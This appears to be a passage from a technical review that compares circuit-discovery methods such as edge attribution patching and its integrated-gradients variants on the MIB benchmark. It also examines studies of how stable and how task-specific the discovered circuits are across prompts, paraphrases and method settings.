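Many comparisons, including Gu and colleagues', use a single task or a single small model. The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues is the broadest test of EAP against its variants because it runs each method on the same prompts and corruptions across several models. It measures how good the circuits are, but not whether a method would find the same circuit with different prompts or settings. Other researchers have studied this repeatability separately, with less encouraging results.

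### Eleven combinations of model and task

The benchmark's circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the science questions of ARC. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Little can be learned from a circuit for a task that the model cannot do, and GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but only 6% of the colour questions. Qwen and Gemma also split numbers into single digits, so only Llama is tested on arithmetic. Mueller and colleagues report results for eleven combinations of task and model.

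IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 in each of its two test sets, one public and one private. The colour questions have only 110 for training and 50 in each test set, so small differences in score on that task mean little.

The table compares EAP with the two five-step versions of EAP-IG on the public test set. All three use corrupted prompts as the baseline. Randomly scored edges have a CPR of about 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of about 0.7.

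| Model and task | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG inputs | CPR, EAP-IG activations | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG inputs | CMD, EAP-IG activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
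| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC easy | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC easy | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
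| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC hard | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

On CPR, EAP-IG with blended inputs beats EAP in every row, averaging 1.56 against 0.93. On CMD, the two methods perform about equally. EAP-IG is better in four rows, EAP is better in three, and they tie in four. Blending activations instead gives the best CMD on both of Qwen's tasks but does badly on ARC in Llama, so the extra compute it needs is hard to justify here too.

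Much of EAP's deficit on CPR seems to come from the signs of its scores. Edges are ranked by signed score for CPR and by absolute value for CMD. On IOI in Qwen, EAP has a CMD of 0.15, which means its faithfulness curve is 0.15 away from 1 on average. The area under that curve is therefore at least 0.85, so EAP would have a CPR of at least 0.85 if edges were ranked by absolute value. With signed scores, its CPR is 0.26, no better than random. On arithmetic in Llama, ranking by absolute value would raise EAP's CPR from 0.55 to at least 0.99. Either EAP gives some important edges the wrong sign, or the circuit needs edges that look harmful when patched alone.

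### Exact patching and learned masks

Mueller and colleagues excluded methods that needed more than a week, so they ran exact edge patching only on the two smaller models, using fewer prompts than they did for the gradient methods.

They also tested uniform gradient sampling (UGS), a method from Li and Janson that learns which edges to keep. UGS gives each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On each training pass, the edge carries its clean value, its corrupted value, or, with probability θ(1 − θ), a random blend of the two. The chance of a blend is 25% at θ = 0.5, where the edge's membership is most uncertain, and 9% at θ = 0.9. Training lowers the circuit's KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for keeping edges. The larger models did not fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one GPU.

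| Model and task | CPR, exact patching | CPR, UGS | CMD, exact patching | CMD, UGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 1.21 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.17 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Exact patching scores best on both measures in GPT-2 small but falls far behind EAP-IG in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching used fewer prompts and tests each edge alone. The number of prompts could matter more, since EAP also scores each edge alone but has a CMD of 0.15, compared with 0.49 for exact patching.

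UGS trains circuits to match the model, and its CMD on IOI is about as good as EAP-IG's. Its CPR on IOI is lower than EAP-IG's, but a higher CPR does not necessarily mean a closer match, because a circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of exactly 1.

The methods rank in a different order again on the small transformer with a known IOI circuit. EAP-IG with blended activations ranks the circuit's edges best, with an AUC of 0.81, followed by UGS at 0.74, EAP at 0.73 and EAP-IG with blended inputs at 0.71. EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average CPR, but it is slightly worse than plain EAP here. Exact patching has an AUC of 0.28, which would become 0.72 if its ranking were reversed, so its scores do carry information about the circuit, and a problem with their signs may explain the low AUC.

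Scoring nodes instead of edges usually did worse, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, which makes node circuits large. But on the multiple-choice task in Llama, attribution patching of single neurons with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG. Its CMD was also higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.14, so its circuits outperformed the full model but matched its behavior less closely than EAP-IG's did.

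### The private test set and the leaderboard

Most results barely change on the private test set, but CPR falls sharply on the hard ARC questions. EAP-IG with blended inputs drops from 0.98 to 0.31 and EAP from 0.82 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 of random scores. EAP-IG's CMD stays at 0.22, so ranking by absolute score would still give a CPR of at least 0.78. The signs of the attribution scores again seem less reliable than their magnitudes. The paper's private-set CPR of 1.61 for EAP-IG on multiple choice in Qwen is probably a misprint, since Mondorf and colleagues measured 1.15 on the same test.

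Mueller and colleagues set up a public leaderboard on Hugging Face that ranks submissions by their private scores, with separate tabs for CPR and CMD. Each tab shows the plain average and a second average of scores transformed by the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to keep any one task from dominating. A rise in CPR from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to that task's transformed score, while a rise from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. For CMD, the function maps scores between 0 (perfect) and 0.75 (random) to values between 0.50 and 0.68, so good methods look almost identical.

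A fair comparison of methods on the leaderboard must also use only the settings they all share. UGS averages a CPR of 1.04 over its three settings, and EAP-IG with blended inputs averages 1.55 over the same three.

EAP-IG had the best average on both measures when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Later publications reported a higher CPR than EAP-IG's for GIM, the multi-step correction and the hybrid ensemble, each in several settings.

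### Scores that change from prompt to prompt

A benchmark score describes circuits built from one training set with one group of settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat the circuit as an estimate, like an average in an opinion poll, and ask how much it would vary if someone repeated the study.

They began with the effects of single edges. In GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than, they patched every edge exactly on each prompt and computed the coefficient of variation:

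coefficient of variation = standard deviation across prompts / |mean across prompts|

The coefficient of variation was often around 0.5 for exact effects. An edge with a mean effect of 0.10 would then have a standard deviation of 0.05, and would have little effect on some prompts. Because patching is exact, this variation comes from the model and the prompts, and a better approximation would not remove it. For EAP's scores, the coefficient was often above 1, so the standard deviation exceeded the mean.

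Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP adds noise to effects that already vary. EAP's scores did vary more relative to their mean, but their standard deviation was generally smaller than that of the exact effects. The coefficient of variation rose because the means shrank even more. This could happen if EAP overestimates an edge on some prompts and gives it the wrong sign on others, so that the scores partly cancel in the average.

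### Resampled, new and reworded prompts

To see how this variation affects whole circuits, the researchers ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They changed the data in three ways, by bootstrapping 100 resampled datasets, generating new datasets for each task, and paraphrasing the prompts.

The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have an index of 15/25 = 0.6. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the model's. The table gives the mean Jaccard index, with the mean circuit error in brackets.

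| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Llama-3.2-1B tuned, Greater-Than | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Llama-3.2-1B tuned, IOI | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
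| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B tuned, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |

The average index is 0.56 for bootstrapping, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. These averages cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Over the five rows with all three values, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect index for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is doubtful, because the reported KL divergence is zero, which would mean that the circuit and the model always predict the same word, yet the circuit error is 0.08.

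Bootstrapping does much worse than new data, which is odd because fresh datasets should differ from one another at least as much as resamples of one dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes of wording while individual edges vary with the sample. But the original IOI data may have been harder to work with. Most of the tuned model's circuits from that data had an error of 0.69 with or without bootstrapping, so resampling did not make them less faithful. Circuits from new datasets had an error of 0.22.

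The instability is real, but much of it occurs in circuits that do not reproduce the model's behavior well. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts is a poor account of the model even if it is repeatable. The best case with a usable circuit is GPT-2 small on IOI, where bootstrapped circuits had an average index of 0.67 and disagreed with the model on 11% of prompts.

### Whether more prompts would help

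Averaging an edge's scores over more prompts reduces the noise. If the standard deviation of the scores across prompts equals their mean, the standard error of the average is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. Large effects therefore become clear with few prompts, even with EAP's noisier scores.

Edges close to the cut-off need far more prompts to rank reliably. Suppose two edges have true mean scores of 0.100 and 0.098, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If their scores vary independently, averaging over 100 prompts ranks them correctly 56% of the time, compared with 67% for 1,000 prompts and 92% for 10,000. A large graph can have many such near-ties, and each can change which edges are selected without changing the circuit's performance much.

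Haklay and colleagues found more stable results when they compared data subsets on IOI in GPT-2 small. The top edges differed by 3.9%, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.92. Méloux and colleagues found an index of 0.67 for the same task and model using different data and another way of selecting edges, so a stability figure is specific to the setup used to measure it.

More data also cannot remove variation between prompts within a task. If a model uses one edge to solve half of the prompts and another edge to solve the rest, both edges will have intermediate average scores however many prompts the researcher adds, and the averaged circuit will not accurately describe how the model solves either half.

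### Different settings, different circuits

The settings researchers choose can matter as much as the prompts. Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the scoring method, the way of combining scores and the activations that replace the clean ones. The table shows their results for Greater-Than in the tuned Llama model and compares each circuit with the 28-edge circuit in the first row, the most typical of the seven. The last column is calculated from the Jaccard index and the sizes of the two circuits.

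| Scores | Combined by | Replacement | Edges | Circuit error | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG inputs | sum | mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 28 |
| EAP-IG inputs | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| EAP-IG inputs | sum | mean at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14 |
| EAP-IG inputs | median | corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |
| EAP-IG activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
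| Mean of two gradients | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 13 |
| EAP | sum | corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |

Both disagreement about edges and differences in circuit size lower the index. In the second row it is only 0.571, even though the 28-edge circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one. In other cases, the circuits do contain different edges. Using the median instead of the sum leaves a 10-edge circuit that shares only three edges with the typical one, and blending activations instead of inputs leaves four shared edges out of 17.

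On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, the researchers varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits consistently excluded more than 98% of the graph. They had little overlap within those 464 edges, only a handful of which appeared in over 80% of the circuits. The most frequent edge, from MLP 10 to the logits, was in 92%. The edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which is often crucial, was in 55%.

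When Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual corrupted prompts with random noise added to the embeddings, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small also depended on the strength of the noise. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2, in the middle of the range they tried.

### Several circuits that work equally well

Two circuits can have low overlap and both be right. When either of two edges is enough on its own, a circuit with only the first and a circuit with only the second are both fully faithful, but their Jaccard index is 0. A tiny difference in scores may determine which one a method returns, and even infinitely many prompts would not make one of them the true circuit.

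Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and distinguish it from the instability they measured. Non-identifiability would produce high instability, but instability can also come from too few prompts or poor estimates, both of which researchers can fix, so high instability does not prove non-identifiability.

Six of the seven Greater-Than circuits have errors of 0.19 or 0.20, although some share few edges. These circuits may be equally faithful, but they could also have similar errors because none is better than an empty circuit. The same could be true on IOI, where five circuits with between 3 and 12 edges all have an error of 0.69. If so, an empty circuit would also have an error of 0.69. To show that several circuits are equally faithful, researchers first have to show that each one beats an empty circuit by a clear margin. Normalised faithfulness includes this comparison.

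### Consistent within a task but not specific to it

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and RelP to test whether circuits recur across prompts of the same task and whether they are specific to that task. A circuit that recurs on every prompt would reveal little about the task if the same components also appeared for other tasks. The tests covered six tasks (addition, Boolean logic, IOI, colour questions, and easy and hard ARC) in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

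They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the top 10% of components. The task's circuit then consists of the components that appear in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. Consistency, which they call reuse, is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of (components in both the prompt's circuit and the task's circuit) / (components in the prompt's circuit)

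With whole heads and MLPs as components, median reuse was 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for RelP. When a component had to appear in all 1,000 circuits to count as reused, EAP-IG's mean reuse was still 38.5%. With individual MLP neurons as components, median reuse was only 3.9% for EAP-IG and 4.5% for RelP.

To test whether the circuits matter, Li and Subramani zeroed each circuit's activations and measured accuracy on 200 further prompts. For comparison, they zeroed random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. Zeroing most circuits lowered accuracy more than zeroing the random sets did, although the difference was small for the Boolean logic circuits at both levels.

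For specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit − average drop from disabling the other tasks' circuits

For heads and MLPs, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. Gaps this small mean that disabling the addition circuit, for example, would on average hurt IOI about as much as disabling the IOI circuit. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

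EAP-IG ranks MLPs very highly, which may explain both the high reuse and the low specificity of the larger components. In the two Gemma models, MLPs make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs among its 234 components, and the top 10% is 23 components. Any two circuits of 23 components drawn only from those MLPs must share at least 20, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which is not specific to any task.

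Splitting the circuits into shared and exclusive parts confirmed that removing the shared part caused most of the accuracy loss. Removing components that belonged to only one of two circuits generally hurt other tasks as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

These results come from sets of nodes, so they apply only indirectly to the edge circuits that EAP is meant to find. Two tasks may use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently, and a node circuit would not show the difference. The results still weaken the common inference that two tasks with overlapping circuits must use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading, that models reuse general-purpose parts because this helps them generalise, and that the shared core therefore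 deserves study in its own right.

### Averaging over paraphrases

*Beyond Patching* tries to build consistency into the method. For each task, its spectral analysis takes 100 prompts and averages gradients over five paraphrases of each. It scores a component by multiplying the component's share of the main gradient directions in its layer by the consistency of the layer's gradients across prompts. This consistency is 1 if the gradients all point the same way and 0.71 for two gradients at right angles.

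The comparison between the spectral method and EAP covers attention heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers converted EAP's edge scores into head scores by summing the absolute values of the edges attached to each head, which discards information about which heads are connected. They then corrupted the highest-ranked heads in turn and recorded how quickly performance fell. On four of six tasks (colours, capitals, gender bias and subject–verb agreement), corrupting the spectral method's first ten heads reduced performance more than corrupting those chosen by EAP, EAP-IG or EAP-IG with the KL divergence. On IOI, EAP-IG matched the spectral method, with the first ten heads from each all belonging to the published circuit.

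This comparison measures how important the chosen heads are, not whether they stay the same when the wording changes. The researchers provide more direct evidence by dividing the average distance between gradients from paraphrases of one prompt by the average distance between gradients from different prompts. The ratio ranged from 0.13 on a version of subject–verb agreement to 0.81 on the colour task, so paraphrasing changed the gradient less than changing the prompt did, but on some tasks only slightly less. A stronger test would run each method on two separate sets of paraphrases and compare the top heads. EAP-IG should get the same paraphrases, since it can also average over them.

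*Beyond Patching* also compares components across 12 tasks and, unlike Li and Subramani, reports some that are highly specific. Nine components, including heads in the first three layers, contributed to every task, while two heads in layers 9 and 10 seemed to serve only numerical comparison. Restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with these two heads raised the logit difference by 0.32 and 0.40 on two versions of Greater-Than. The paper's text reports no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but its table lists a significant drop of 0.50 on IOI. The test therefore does not show that the heads are specific to numbers, although they may well matter most there.

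### Reporting a circuit with its uncertainty

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to publish evidence of stability with each circuit. They recommend using at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. In their own bootstrap experiments, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement reaches 0.8, and that result is doubtful. They also recommend varying the main settings and the corruption, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under some of them.

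Bootstrapping EAP-IG takes a manageable amount of computation because each prompt's scores do not depend on the other prompts. A program can store the scores once and average a different selection for each bootstrap sample, without running the model again for scoring. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, it would store about 32 million scores. Evaluating the 100 circuits still requires new runs of the model.

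A single index treats all edges as equally important, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, so a circuit with a stable core can look unstable because its minor edges change. Listing how often each edge appears would distinguish the core from the minor edges, much as *CIRCUS* does for different cut-offs. But these frequencies don't show whether one edge substitutes for another. If half of the circuits contain only edge a and the other half only edge b, each edge has a frequency of 50%, the same as if both appeared together in half of the circuits. Keeping only edges above 80% would remove both and leave a circuit that fails. Researchers would also need to report which edges replace one another, which they can determine from the full set of bootstrapped circuits.
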